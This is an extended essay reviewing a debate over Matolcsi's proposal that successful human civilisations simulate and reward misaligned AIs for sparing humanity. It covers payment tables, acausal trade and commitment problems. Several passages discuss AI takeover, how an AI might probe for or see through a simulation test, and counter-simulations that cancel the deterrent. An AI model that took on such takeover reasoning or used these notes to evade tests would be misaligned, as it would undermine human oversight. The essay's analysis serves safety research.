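| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves humanity alone | 10 planets, less a deduction in proportion to the people it kills in taking over |
| Permanently leaves some human population alive and free | At least 2 planets |
| Kills everyone physically but runs their uploaded minds in a virtual world | 2 planets, if the uploads have experiences like those of the originals |
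| Also improves life on Earth | 10 planets more |

The improvements would have to be ones that Matolcsi later approves of and that the people living on Earth don't really object to. He promises to judge them conservatively.

The scale gives an AI that has already killed many people a reason to stop. But the offer for uploads weakens the case for leaving people physically alive. Suppose storing and running the uploads takes almost none of the AI's resources. It can then collect two planets for the uploads and still use the Earth, so keeping people alive earns it only eight more planets. It will spare them only if 8p > 1 − p, which raises the threshold for p from 1/11 to 1/9. Below that threshold, it scans everyone and dismantles the Earth. Matolcsi offers little for uploads because he wants people to survive in the ordinary sense, and offering even less would serve that aim better.

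Soares argued that even an AI willing to give humans something wouldn't know what they really want, since nobody has worked out how to specify it. Matolcsi thinks his plan doesn't need a specification. An AI in training already learns to predict what the humans who rate it will approve of, and guessing what simulators would reward is a similar task, though harder because the AI has never dealt with them. But he is only asking the AI to leave people alone, and it can get that roughly right without a full account of what is good for them.

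### Asking for more from an AI with modest goals

An AI that wants every possible paperclip won't give up most of the universe for a few planets. Other AIs might want only to survive, protect their reward signal, or finish a large but limited task, as Nelson's calculating AI did. They would have little use for most of the universe, and Matolcsi thinks humans could ask them for nearly all of it.

He would ask such an AI to build a successor that is aligned with humans and hand over power to it. The AI could make one exception to that alignment by requiring the successor to protect it and leave it room to finish its task. A copy that did this would be certain to survive or to reach its goal. A copy that kept power but left people alone would have a 50% chance, and one that harmed people would have at most a 25% chance.

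How attractive these odds are to the AI depends on its prospects if it is the original. The example below uses invented figures for those prospects and assumes the AI has an even chance of being a copy.

| What the AI does | Chance of survival if a copy | Chance of survival if the original | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands power to an aligned successor | 100% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Keeps power, leaves people alone | 50% | 99% | 74.5% |
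| Harms people | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |

Handing over power is the best choice here whenever the AI's chance of being a copy is above about 7%.

Unlike the basic offer, this version of the plan uses switching off as a penalty. This is a threat compared with leaving the simulation alone, even though uncooperative copies keep some chance of survival.

He adds a rule for AIs that never try to take over. If AIs could earn the reward only by taking power and handing it back, one that would otherwise have behaved well might attempt a takeover. So if a capable AI in a simulation chooses not to scheme, and lets its makers train it into an aligned one, the simulators will save a copy from before the training changed its values. They will revive that copy outside the simulation and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and gave up power.

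An AI that wants to survive could also keep the universe and run many simulations of its own youth, in which every copy lives. Simulations that offered no reward made no difference to the paperclip maximiser, but they might matter to this AI because survival is what it wants. If it treats its decision to run them as evidence that it is in one, then with the figures above, 28 such copies for each original would make keeping power and harming people as attractive as handing power over. Matolcsi said he didn't know how to reason about this. Even so, the AI would do better to run its simulations and leave people alone, since it would give up so little by sparing them. He later agreed with commenters that the larger bargain would probably fail, because humans are not the only ones who could make such an AI an offer.

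### Why the AI must bind itself first

The simulators refuse to pay an AI that checks whether it is in a simulation before it changes its code, because if the original AI discovered it was real, it would know no payment was coming and have no reason left to spare anyone.

A little evidence would remove the AI's doubt. If it starts out thinking it is equally likely to be a copy or the original, evidence ten times more likely in base reality than in a simulation would lower the probability it assigns to being a copy to the threshold of 1/11. Seeing its own probes reach thousands of stars might be such evidence.

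For this reason Matolcsi counts several things as investigation besides deliberate experiments. The AI must not begin settling space on a large scale, run computations chosen to use a lot of the simulators' computing power, or build successors so intelligent that they might see through the simulation. It can take as long as it needs, even a century, to make the change to its own code reliable, provided it harms nobody and puts off the rest of its plans in the meantime.

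### What delay does to the price

If sparing people delayed the AI's expansion by a century, it might give up much more than the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that resources on its home planet matter most at the start of its expansion, and Matolcsi accepts that this delay could be the real loss from sparing people. The fastest way to launch probes to other stars may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would leave it uninhabitable, so keeping the planet habitable could delay the launch.

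Starting later means reaching fewer galaxies, because space is expanding. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) defines the affectable universe as the region that a signal sent today could ever reach. On the standard model of cosmology, it has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. With the expansion of space factored out, the radius shrinks by about one light year each year. This puts about three more galaxies out of reach every year, or roughly one part in five billion of the total volume.

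Losing one year would mean losing three galaxies, which would contain at least 150 billion stars, based on Ord's count of the stars in the affectable universe. An AI that expected to lose even that much time would turn down the basic offer of ten planets.

As a share of the whole, though, the loss is tiny. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord argues that the relative loss is what matters and that humanity has no need to rush into space. Even a million-year delay would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. The EA Forum's entry on the subject cites Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, for a yearly loss of no more than about one part in ten billion. He reasons that since the universe has existed for some ten billion years, one more year is unlikely to use up more than about that fraction of what remains.

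If aliens are expanding towards the AI, delay would also let them take some of the territory that it would otherwise have reached first. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, since if such civilisations were more common, one would already have taken the Earth. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of the territory it could otherwise reach.

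He doesn't show the calculation, and the bound looks slightly low. Suppose rivals surround the AI at that distance, and both sides start now and expand at nearly the speed of light. They meet halfway, 50 million light years out. If the AI starts a year late, the border moves inwards by half a light year, which reduces the AI's radius by one part in a hundred million and its volume by about three parts in a hundred million. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

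To make up for delay, the simulators have to pay in shares of the universe. If a year's delay costs the original a share d, and a compliant copy receives a share f of an equally large universe, the AI gains by sparing people when pf > (1 − p)d. The smallest payments that would do are then:

| Cost of one year's delay | If the AI's chance of being a copy is 1/2 | If it is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| One part in 5 billion (no aliens) | One part in 5 billion | One part in 500 million |
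| One part in 100 million (Matolcsi's upper bound) | One part in 100 million | One part in 10 million |

Matolcsi would have the simulators pay each AI significantly more than it expects to lose. He thinks enough people care about their families to raise about one part in ten million of a successful civilisation's resources. A commenter who mostly agreed with the post also thought the total should be nearer to one part in ten million than to a few planets. A separate problem is whether there are enough of these payers for the number of AIs they would have to pay.

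The AI might also lose nothing by the delay. Before it launches probes it can't call back, it has good reason to take the time to make sure its successors will share its goals. It could build its factories on Mars in the meantime. Some AIs may not care about a few galaxies at the edge of the reachable universe.

Another commenter raised a risk that could matter more to the AI than the delay. If it spares people while it is still getting established, they might build a rival AI, or something else might go wrong. If sparing them adds one chance in a million that the AI loses everything, that is as bad for it as 5,000 years of delay at Ord's rate. With an even chance of being a copy, it would want at least a millionth of the payers' universe in return, ten times what Matolcsi hopes to raise. The AI can reduce this risk by disarming people and watching them closely, which his terms allow if it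 does no more than necessary. The payment it would require therefore depends a great deal on how secure it feels when it decides.

### AIs that the offer can't reach

Matolcsi lists several ways the plan could fail no matter how much the payers offer. The simplest is that the AI doesn't take simulations seriously and sees no reason to give up a planet for a reward from people it has never seen. He guesses that such an AI would struggle to carry out the complicated plot a takeover requires, but he also notes that some people are very shrewd in politics and would never act on an argument about simulations. A larger payment wouldn't help if the AI gives the payers no chance of existing, because the expected reward would still be zero.

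A misaligned AI might also have goals that it would be wrong to reward. Matolcsi finds it plausible that an AI trained on human writing would end up with strong preferences about people or other sentient beings. He would let an AI have its ten planets if it wanted to fill them with contented rats on heroin, but not if it wanted to fill them with suffering.

In that case the simulators would promise to look for a substitute that the AI valued as much. Matolcsi's example is an AI that loves fox-hunting. It might accept thirty planets on which to hunt robot foxes that feel nothing, though it finds them less authentic. If it values a planet of robot foxes more than a third as much as a planet of real ones, it would prefer this offer to ten planets of real foxes. Matolcsi would offer such AIs large rewards for giving up the worst of their plans everywhere, not only on Earth. He accepts that with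 some AIs no decent compromise may exist, and an AI that foresaw this would have no reason to hold back.

The remaining case is an AI whose life is miserable. It might suffer in proportion to how much of the universe isn't yet paperclips, but still want to keep running so that it can make more. Matolcsi's simulators would refuse to create such an AI. The AI could work this out and conclude that it isn't in a simulation, which would remove this reason not to kill everyone. Matolcsi considers this unlikely and would accept the risk, because he thinks the rule against creating miserable lives matters more.

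The same reasoning applies to anything else the simulators would refuse to do. If an AI knows they would never do something, and sees that it has been done, it knows that it is not one of their copies. Each moral rule the simulators adopt therefore exempts some AIs from the deterrent, unless the rule concerns something the AI can't observe.

### The ethics of running the simulations

The people in the simulations raise a larger moral problem than the AIs do. A convincing simulation of a society about to build AI would seem to need billions of inhabitants, with all their ordinary suffering, and some of the simulated societies would then go through a violent takeover. A thousand simulations of a world of eight billion would contain eight trillion people. The simulators step in when they notice the AI harming people, but by then it has already done some harm.

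Matolcsi proposes that, as a general rule, simulators should do everything they can to ensure that every being they create ends up glad to have existed. He would prefer the humans and animals in the simulation to be p-zombies, which behave exactly like conscious beings but have no experiences. Failing that, volunteers from outside the simulation could play the parts. The AI can't observe whether the people around it are conscious, so neither arrangement would necessarily reveal the simulation.

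It is unclear whether p-zombies are possible. Many philosophers think that anything that works just like a human mind would also have experiences. If they are right, the simulators could use only volunteers. If neither p-zombies nor volunteers worked without alerting the AI, Matolcsi would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly would eventually be grateful for their lives. He acknowledges that not everyone believes a later benefit can make up for every harm, and that people with free will might never become grateful.

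His fallback of using real planets instead of software makes this worse. The people there would be real, so they could not be p-zombies or actors, and generations of them would have lived and died before the test began.

The AI itself can't be an actor, because the test is about how it behaves. The simulators also can't avoid the problem by creating only AIs without feelings, because a sentient AI would then know that it was in base reality. Matolcsi concludes that the simulators have obligations to every AI they create, including those that refuse to cooperate. They don't have to keep each one running forever, but it should end up satisfied that it existed. He is unsure whether they would have the right to tamper with its thinking.

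One commenter suggested that the successful civilisation could avoid creating anybody by predicting what a misaligned AI would do. If it could predict this accurately, it could decide on that basis to use ten planets for whatever the AI would have wanted. Matolcsi was unsure whether anyone could predict such a complex mind without in effect running it. Prediction would also influence fewer AIs than simulation. An AI that follows updateless decision theory might spare people for the sake of planets it will never see, but one that reasons causally would not, because without simulations it could be sure that it was the original.

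## Whether surviving humans could afford the trade

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi treats his simulation plan as a form of acausal trade between branches where alignment succeeded and branches where it failed. He finds simulations easier to reason about, but thinks the trade version is a useful reminder that people in the successful branches have to give something up, more than one planet for every Earth that a misaligned AI spares.

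Whether surviving humans could afford the trade depends on how many branches they survive in, compared with how many need rescuing. Soares, Matolcsi and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt debated this at length in 2024.

### Soares's case against free gifts

Soares argued in a 2022 essay that decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things. He was answering people who expected an AI with a sophisticated decision theory to leave humanity a few stars out of a general spirit of cooperation. Soares replied that such an AI cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. Even an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem will take both if someone filled the boxes without regard to what it would do. The same agent will defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move doesn't depend on the agent's.

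Soares thinks that people who build a misaligned AI by accident are in the same position as the rock. Suppose they look over the AI's code, guess that there is a 50% chance it will share half the universe with them, and release it because they are happy with an expected quarter of the universe. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and that AI would end up with twice as many paperclips because it would keep the half that the other AI would share.

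Someone has to offer the AI more than it would give up in the trade. Soares considers a plan in which humans ask the AI for half the universe and then use their half to run simulations that reward it. If the reward is 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51% by agreeing and 100% by refusing. He also doesn't expect much help from kind agents elsewhere, because an agent that wants more flourishing civilisations can create them with fewer resources where a friendly AI is already in charge than by trading with a paperclip maximiser for space.

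Matolcsi accepts the arithmetic about half the universe, but his plan asks the AI for only one planet and offers ten in return. Those ten would come from branches where humans solved alignment themselves, not from anything the AI had given them. The objection that humans could build elsewhere with fewer resources is harder to dismiss, but it applies only to people who want as much flourishing as possible. Matolcsi wants particular people to survive, and building elsewhere wouldn't save them.

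### The price

Let f be the measure of the branches where humans succeed, as a share of all the branches being considered, and suppose that a misaligned AI wins in the rest. In each successful branch people pay a share s of their universe. Sparing people costs each AI a share k of its own. The AIs gain from the deal if:

fs > (1 − f)k

The left side is what they receive across all the branches, and the right side is what they give up. Soares gives a simpler version for when success is rare. If humanity survives in one part in X of reality and offers one part in Y of its universe, then 1/(X × Y) has to be more than the AI gives up to preserve people.

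| Measure of successful branches (f) | Cost to the AI (k) | Share survivors must pay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ | About 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | About 100 times everything they own |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²² | About 10⁻¹² |

Matolcsi's upper bound for the AI's loss from a year's delay is 10⁻⁸ of the reachable universe, and one star is roughly 10⁻²² of it. If humans succeed in only one branch in ten billion, the survivors can easily compensate the AI for leaving a star to the people in the other branches, but not for a year's delay. Whether the trade works therefore depends largely on whether the AI can spare people without slowing down.

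Suppose that the eight billion people alive today divide a successful universe equally. Matolcsi uses this as a rough model, though he doesn't expect exactly that to happen. Under this model, 80 people own one part in a hundred million, and 80,000 people own the 10⁻⁵ in the first row. Matolcsi hopes to raise one part in ten million, or the shares of 800 people. If offering that share has to compensate for a year's delay, the deal works if f is above one in eleven.

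The condition assumes that the AI values resources linearly, so that a second galaxy is worth as much to it as the first. An AI with diminishing returns might accept far less, because a first star in a branch where it has nothing could be worth much more to it than the last star in a universe it already owns.

The condition also limits the whole approach, because no payment helps if f is zero. One participant in the discussion described such trades as a multiplier on success at alignment. They increase the value of that success but give nobody a reason to work on something other than alignment.

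### Why a 50% chance is not half the branches

Soares thinks it is a mistake to put f at one half, where surviving humans would have to give up little to make the trade, just because you think humanity has an even chance of solving alignment. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. Your credence in heads is 50%, but you shouldn't expect half of a thousand tosses to land heads, because they will all land the same way.

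Soares suspects that success at alignment depends mostly on facts of computer science that are the same in every branch. Those facts may make alignment easy enough that civilisation can succeed despite blundering, or so hard that civilisation is nowhere near up to the task. A person who can't tell which is true may reasonably put the chance of success at 50%, even though almost every branch succeeds in the first case and almost none in the second. If people fail, they are probably in the second case, where hardly any branches contain survivors who could trade with the AI.

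This argument is strongest against an AI that already knows which hypothesis is true. Suppose alignment succeeds in 99.9% of branches if it is easy and in one in ten billion if it is hard, and the AI initially thought the two equally likely. Its victory is evidence that alignment is hard and lowers the chance that it is easy to about 0.1%. But if alignment is easy, there are 999 successful branches that can contribute to the payment for every branch where an AI wins. These effects roughly cancel, so an AI that has learned only that it won should value the deal about as highly as if f were one half.

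To do better, the AI would have to study how hard alignment was for humans. A commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that this requires evidence about how capable humans are, which an AI can't have from the start. Simulators could therefore require it to commit before gathering any, the commenter noted. That would help with a young AI, but not with one that already understood alignment well enough to see that its makers never had a chance of aligning it.

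### Seventy-five coincidences

Soares gave an example of how quickly the survivors' resources could run out. In it, a doomed civilisation is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success. Each coincidence halves the measure of the successful branches, leaving them with 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. That is roughly one star's share of the reachable universe. If the survivors handed over everything they had, they could just about secure one star for the humans in the failed branches.

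The figure of 75 is therefore a threshold, not an estimate of anyone's chances. Soares picked it because it is where a whole universe stops being enough to buy a star. Ord's star count would put the threshold nearer 70, which doesn't affect the argument. Soares also guessed that if a population comes nowhere near solving the problem, the branches in which those same people survive are probably much thinner than 2⁻⁷⁵.

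Matolcsi first took this to be about the last 60 seconds before someone switches the AI on, and couldn't see why they mattered. Soares had meant it more loosely, as part of a range of those who might compensate the AI. At one end are people almost identical to those who died, who would care about them most but are nearly all dead too. At the other end is every species that ever evolved, which includes plenty of survivors but also an enormous number of lost worlds that need help.

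### Going further back

Matolcsi thinks the humans who compensate the AI could even come from branches that split from ours 200 years ago, as long as the people there were similar enough that his writing the proposal here is evidence that somebody wrote one there. They only need to have been unsure about alignment before it succeeded, which he expects of most human civilisations that build AI.

He also thought that chance events could change a great deal within a few years. Taiwan might suffer a nuclear attack that halts chip development, and a president in El Salvador might be persuaded to legalise experiments in genetically enhancing babies. Neither event has much to do with the facts of computer science, but together they might give people enough time and ability to solve alignment. For the measure of success to be below 2⁻⁷⁵, every such route has to be almost impossible.

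Greenblatt turned this into an argument about Soares himself. Suppose Soares is 35 and the risk of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher without him. If Soares thought his influence was much smaller, it would be surprising that he works on the problem. A little quantum randomness 35 years ago determined whether he or a sibling was conceived. So a single chance event can change humanity's prospects by one part in ten billion, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Many people alive today were already adults then, and Greenblatt thinks they would still care about versions of themselves and their children in branches that split off at that time.

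The same reasoning works over ten years, with smaller numbers. A few chance events could change the weather and spare Soares an illness, giving him an extra week of work. If his career lasts 20 years, a week is about a thousandth of it, and the extra week would change the risk by one part in ten trillion, still about four billion times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi argued that if chance can't change the risk by more than 2⁻⁷⁵, neither can anyone's career, and Soares should buy bednets against malaria instead.

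Soares answered that a person can have good reason to act even in a deterministic universe, because she doesn't know which outcome is determined. He works on AI risk for the sake of the worlds where the outcome depends on what people do. This answer exposes a gap in Greenblatt's argument, which Greenblatt had partly acknowledged when he called it messy. Soares's influence of one in ten billion is an average across possible situations. He might make a large difference if alignment is moderately hard and none if it is hopeless, and the people who need rescuing are more likely to be in the hopeless case.

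The two sides ended up closer than they began. Soares agreed that 75 chance events starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough to save a doomed civilisation, since they could change who is born. His best guess was that 75 events starting in 2024 would not be enough, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and expected that an argument could change his mind. He thought chance events were very unlikely to save people who could already hear the AI's factories coming.

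Greenblatt and Matolcsi accepted that even if the 2⁻⁷⁵ figure is wrong, surviving humans may not have enough to offer in the trade. Greenblatt said that trading would be difficult if only one branch in ten billion survived. Matolcsi said much the same about one in a billion, if sparing people delays the AI by a year. The second row of the table shows why.

### Choosing whom to rescue

Survivors from further back are easier to find, but Soares argues that they may care more about populations closer to their own, and that they have many lost worlds to choose from.

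Matolcsi points out that only the ratio of failed to successful branches matters, because although there are many failed branches to save, there are also many successful branches to save them. The condition above already includes this ratio, so the number of lost worlds adds no separate difficulty. Suppose one branch in a billion succeeds. The survivors in each successful branch could toss 30 quantum coins to select one of the billion lost civilisations and devote a millionth of their universe to it. On average, each lost civilisation would receive 10⁻¹⁵ of a universe, which is about a million stars by Ord's count.

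Soares's deeper worry was that survivors can only imagine civilisations that might have died, because they have no list of those that really did. He compared the real ones to thin, wiggly curves etched on a disk, where most randomly picked points miss every curve. If the survivors' guesses leave 50 yes-or-no questions open about which civilisations were real, only about one guess in 10¹⁵ is right, and the million stars are effectively worth less than a billionth of a star. Soares thought even superintelligences might leave a thousand such questions open.

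Another commenter made a similar point about the AIs. If describing a misaligned AI takes 100 bits of information, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones, or about 10³⁰, and nobody can give ten planets to each. Matolcsi replied that people in each successful branch could use a quantum randomizer to pick one AI and give the planets to it. A given AI would be picked in only one successful branch out of 10³⁰, but it also wins in only about one failed branch out of 10³⁰, so what it receives and what it gives up shrink by the same factor.

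That reply works if the wheel produces each kind of AI about as often as the real world does. Soares objected that it would mostly produce AIs that never exist anywhere else. He withdrew this objection after a private discussion in which Matolcsi proposed a bet and the two tried to agree on its terms. An AI doesn't know whether it is the kind that arises naturally or the kind that exists only in somebody's simulation. If convincing simulations of both kinds offer a reward for sparing people, and the AI sees no difference in values between the two groups, then sparing people leaves such AIs in control of more resources overall, so each of them can expect to gain by doing so.

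Soares also saw that simulators might not need to guess, because they could wait until a species evolved in their own region of space and was about to build a misaligned AI, then use that AI as their sample. He still thought that fooling a superintelligence about its surroundings would be hard, and that the simulators could buy much less if they failed. He concluded that the plan amounts to aliens buying people from the AI, so they might as well introduce themselves and offer a trade. Matolcsi still wanted to run some simulations with invented inhabitants, which could protect people where no friendly aliens are within reach.

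### Other species as payers

If human survivors are too rare, other evolved species might make up the shortfall. Greenblatt guesses, conservatively in his view, that evolved life ends up with 1% of all resources across the multiverse and would spend a millionth of that on saving other species from extermination, which comes to one part in a hundred million. With f at 1%, this just covers the AI's loss from sparing people if that loss is also one part in a hundred million. If the loss is nearer Ord's figure of one part in five billion for a year, it is about 50 times what the AI needs.

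Soares was willing to assume the 1%. He doubted the millionth, because he expected species to spend their money on creatures more like themselves.

Greenblatt answered that surviving humans might make the trade as insurance. For example, the inhabitants of three planets might each be about to build an advanced AI, with an independent 50% chance of losing control of it. They agree that any planet that succeeds will use up to a thousandth of its future resources to compensate the AIs on the planets that fail for sparing their creators. The agreement raises the chance of survival for each planet's inhabitants from 50% to 87.5%, because they all survive unless all three planets fail.

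Soares objected that competent species could work out that they were competent and leave the insurance pool. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumour, whom others won't share health insurance with. Greenblatt said that the smoker should have joined at age ten. He compared this to counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin. An updateless agent would pay even after working out the digit, and an updateless species would likewise honour the insurance after finding out that it had never needed it.

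Soares replied that the offer is like a contract that becomes void if you read the small print, since it only appeals to a species that avoids thinking about how competent it is. In his view, an agent should be suspicious of anyone who offers such a contract, particularly when the fact it has to ignore is connected to its ability to reason. He also thought that a competent species would have better uses for its insurance budget. For example, if it worried that a few rogues might launch an AI too early, it could work out what that AI would want and make the offer to it directly.

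Greenblatt denied that anyone was trying to cheat a more competent species. Soares seemed to give humanity something like a 15% chance, so humans might well be the ones who pay. The pool would consist of civilisations that looked about equally promising beforehand. Greenblatt expected more than one in a thousand of them to keep control of their universe, even in the worst tenth of scenarios. This case corresponds to the first row of the table, where a payment of 10⁻⁵ covers a year's delay, so a premium of a thousandth would be more than enough.

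Greenblatt conceded that the case for paying to save one's own species, or one much like it, is clearer than the case for paying to save aliens in general, and that he had mixed the two up. After his discussion with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that the share of aliens who would pay because of an agreement is not vanishingly small. He still expected most buyers to act on a whim and do strange things with the people they bought.

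I find Greenblatt's one in a thousand hard to assess, and so much depends on it.

He offers it as a guess about how strongly alignment failures are correlated across civilisations. If alignment is hopeless for every civilisation in the pool for the same reason, none will be left to carry out its side of the trade.

### Competing offers and cheaper rescues

Other agents may also want something from the AI. Soares's example is an AI that wants staples, in another doomed branch that has more measure than the branch where humans survived. It offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser will turn its own last planet into staples.

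Two AIs with linear values can't both gain from this swap. If the paperclip maximiser's branch has a measure of 1 and the other branch has a measure of m, the staple maximiser gives up 2m and receives 1, so it gains only if m is below one half. The paperclip maximiser makes the opposite exchange, so it gains only if m is above one half. To both gain, they would need some further advantage, such as a design for an object that serves both their purposes.

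Humans can outbid such rivals because they would give many planets for Earth. Matolcsi expects few others to value it that highly, since nothing they want to protect is on it. Some aliens might want human minds for their own purposes. Greenblatt notes that an AI can copy a stored mind for free and sell it to several buyers, but that wouldn't settle a contest over living people.

Survivors might also decide to use their planets for something else. Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, since two people have more fun in the same room than in separate rooms. Matolcsi replied in his post that the decision doesn't have to be unanimous, because a small group could give up part of its own share. He added that anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children should admit it if they wouldn't give up a billionth of the universe to prevent that.

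Several commenters suggested that survivors could instead rescue the doomed people by simulating them and bringing them out of the simulation before the AI kills them, without giving the AI anything. Matolcsi admitted that his preference for ordinary survival might be incoherent, but he would still give up resources for it because it has far more than a hundred-millionth of the weight in his decisions.

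### Whether the number of simulations matters

Suppose humans succeed in 1% of branches and set aside 10,000 planets in each of those branches. They could give all the planets to one simulated AI or divide them among a thousand. An original, unsimulated AI gives up one planet by sparing the Earth.

| Copies in each successful branch | Payment to each | AI's chance of being a copy | Expected gain from sparing people | Expected loss |
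|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 planets | 1% | 100 planets | 0.99 planets |
| 1,000 | 10 planets | 91% | 9.1 planets | 0.09 planets |

The gain is about 101 times the loss in both rows. An updateless AI doesn't need the table, because the survivors hand over 10,000 planets per successful branch either way.

Trading with a causal AI requires at least one simulated copy of it, but the number of copies beyond that makes no difference if the AI weights every copy equally and multiplies correctly. A real AI, however, might dismiss a 1% chance of being in a simulation and take a 91% chance seriously, so Matolcsi wants to divide the payment among many copies. This could backfire if the AI's credence stayed at 1% however many copies there were, because a payment of ten planets would then be worth 0.1 planets to it on average, and it would refuse.

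Soares was skeptical of plans that depend on the AI making the specific reasoning mistake humans need. He thought humans were about as likely to produce that flaw as to produce an aligned AI. Greenblatt expected that an AI so easily swayed by simulations would lose all its resources to other simulators, and that humans would have to trade with whoever ended up with them. Matolcsi answered that a successful humanity might be the first simulator the AI thought of, in which case people could get their planet before anyone else made a demand.

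Matolcsi also suggested changing what the AI sees in the simulations. Some could show a humanity less competent than the real one, so that an AI that had beaten an incompetent humanity could suspect that more capable humans were running its world. Others might show a much smaller universe, so that the AI would suspect a larger and richer one outside. Greenblatt at first thought that these changes would influence only causal AIs, or ones that reasoned poorly. He accepted the first idea once Matolcsi described it as insurance, with competent civilisations rescuing less competent ones. He doubted that the second would work as intended, because rescuers have to use more resources to save places with greater measure.

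### When the AI runs simulations of its own

An AI that has conquered the universe could simulate its own youth many times, giving its younger self less reason to think that humans are testing it. Suppose humans control one of 100 branches and misaligned AIs control the other 99. The humans run a thousand simulations and reward the AI with ten planets in each. A young AI's chance of being in one of them is 1,000 in 1,099, or 91%. If each victorious AI then runs 10,000 simulations of its own youth, this adds 990,000 copies, and the chance that humans are testing any particular young AI falls to about 0.1%. The commenter who proposed this thought the AI could do it easily, since the simulations could be short and crude and the AI would have far more resources than the humans.

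As with the ten-planet offer, the extra copies influence only an AI that bases its decision on whether it is probably being tested. If an AI instead compares the planets gained and lost, sparing people still earns 10,000 planets from the humans, while the 99 originals give up one planet each. To cancel that incentive by rewarding copies for killing people, each victorious AI would have to give away about 100 planets to save one.

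Even that reward might have no effect on a paperclip maximiser. The older AI would have made paperclips from those planets anyway, so giving them to a copy that cares about the total number of paperclips doesn't increase that total. The human offer does increase it, because humans would otherwise have used the planets for something else.

Causal AIs are the most likely to be swayed by the number of simulations, but a causal AI would also have no reason to run reassuring simulations after its victory. Nothing it did then could change what its younger self had decided. It would have to commit itself to running them while it was still young.

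The same commenter had a more general reason for doubting that simulations could improve humanity's position. Suppose Alice and Bob are about to fight over a pie, and Bob has probability p of winning. They might agree to divide it instead, with Bob getting a share of roughly p. Bob can't enlarge his share by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins. Likewise, if humanity's p is only large enough to secure one more year of survival, simulations won't extend it. Greenblatt agreed that the simulations don't increase Bob's share, but he thought that a hundred-millionth of the pie would probably be enough to keep people alive.

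## What the AI must know about its creators

Even a generous payment has no effect on an AI that doesn't expect anyone to make it. The AI never meets the people who would pay, so it has to work out what they would do from what it knows about its own makers. Depending on the argument, it may need to believe up to four things:

1. Beings like its creators could have solved alignment.
2. After succeeding, they would simulate AIs like this one, or pay them.
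3. They would reward an AI for sparing people, and not for something else.
4. They could model this AI accurately.

| Argument | Could they have succeeded? | Would they follow through? | Would they reward sparing people? | Could they model this AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson's promise | Needed | Needed: they run the test | Needed, but the promise states it | Needed, including what the AI has observed |
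| Anthropic capture | Not needed: any simulators will do | Somebody must run simulations | Needed, and the AI has to guess it | Not needed: someone inside the simulation may have built the AI |
| Matolcsi's offer | Needed | Needed: they simulate and pay | Needed, but his post states it | Partly: the simulated societies must produce AIs like this one |
| Trade between branches | Needed | Needed: they pay | Needed | Needed: both its choice and its goals |
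| Judgement by other agents | Not needed | Not needed, but the other agents must respond to what the AI did | Needed: they must care how it treated its makers | They only have to learn or predict how it behaved |

An AI that doubts some of these beliefs might still accept a deal if the reward is large enough. Suppose it gives humans a 10% chance of having succeeded. If they did, it gives a 50% chance that they followed through, then an 80% chance that they reward sparing people, and then a 50% chance that they modelled it correctly. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of being rewarded. In the 90% of cases where humans fail, sparing them means giving up one planet. The reward therefore has to be more than 45 planets (0.9 / 0.02). If any of the four chances were zero, no reward would be enough.

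Civilisations that succeed in aligning their AI can also adjust to a misaligned AI's doubts about whether success was possible. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi suggests that a successful civilisation could later work out how likely its success had been, and run more simulations if it had been lucky. A commenter added that if success had been likely, the AI would already have a reason to suspect a simulation, because a staged defeat would explain how it had beaten makers who should have been able to align it. But the AI has this reason only if it already thinks that somebody stages such defeats. Otherwise it can only conclude that something unlikely happened.

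### Whether anyone can bind the survivors

In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Wei Dai, who first set out updateless decision theory, said he could see no way for people today to commit to Matolcsi's plan that would still bind them after the transition to a world with superhuman AI. The AI therefore can't know whether the survivors will choose to carry out the plan, and Dai thought this greatly weakened the argument.

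Matolcsi wanted to promise to pay because he feared that once he was safe, he would no longer think the trade worthwhile. He described the promise as his current self yelling at his future self to pay anyway. Dai asked why the future self would listen, since an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures.

Like the passenger in Parfit's hitchhiker after she reaches the city, the survivors are already safe, and paying can't make them any safer. An updateless survivor would still pay. Dai said that if his future self followed something like updateless decision theory, it would be because he thought it was the right thing to do, not because of a past commitment. Soares also doesn't need an earlier promise to make him pay the driver. He would pay because, when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert.

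This allows survivors to compensate the AI without a binding promise, but the AI then has to predict what they will believe about decision theory and morality. Greenblatt thought that a commitment made today helps only under narrow assumptions. Someone who cares about people in other branches as much as those in her own can compensate the AI later. Someone who follows updateless decision theory will do so anyway, and someone who follows causal decision theory has no reason to think that her commitment affects anyone in another branch. The remaining case is someone who follows evidential decision theory and cares more about her own branch. Her commitment is evidence that similar people elsewhere are making one too, and some of them might save her.

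Matolcsi granted that nobody can make a truly binding commitment, but he thought the child's vow supported his argument. He expected that a child who solemnly promised to spend one part in a hundred million of any future fortune on action figures would usually do it after becoming a rich adult. For someone with $10 billion, that would be $100. Another commenter knew a few adults who had made such commitments to themselves, but wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through.

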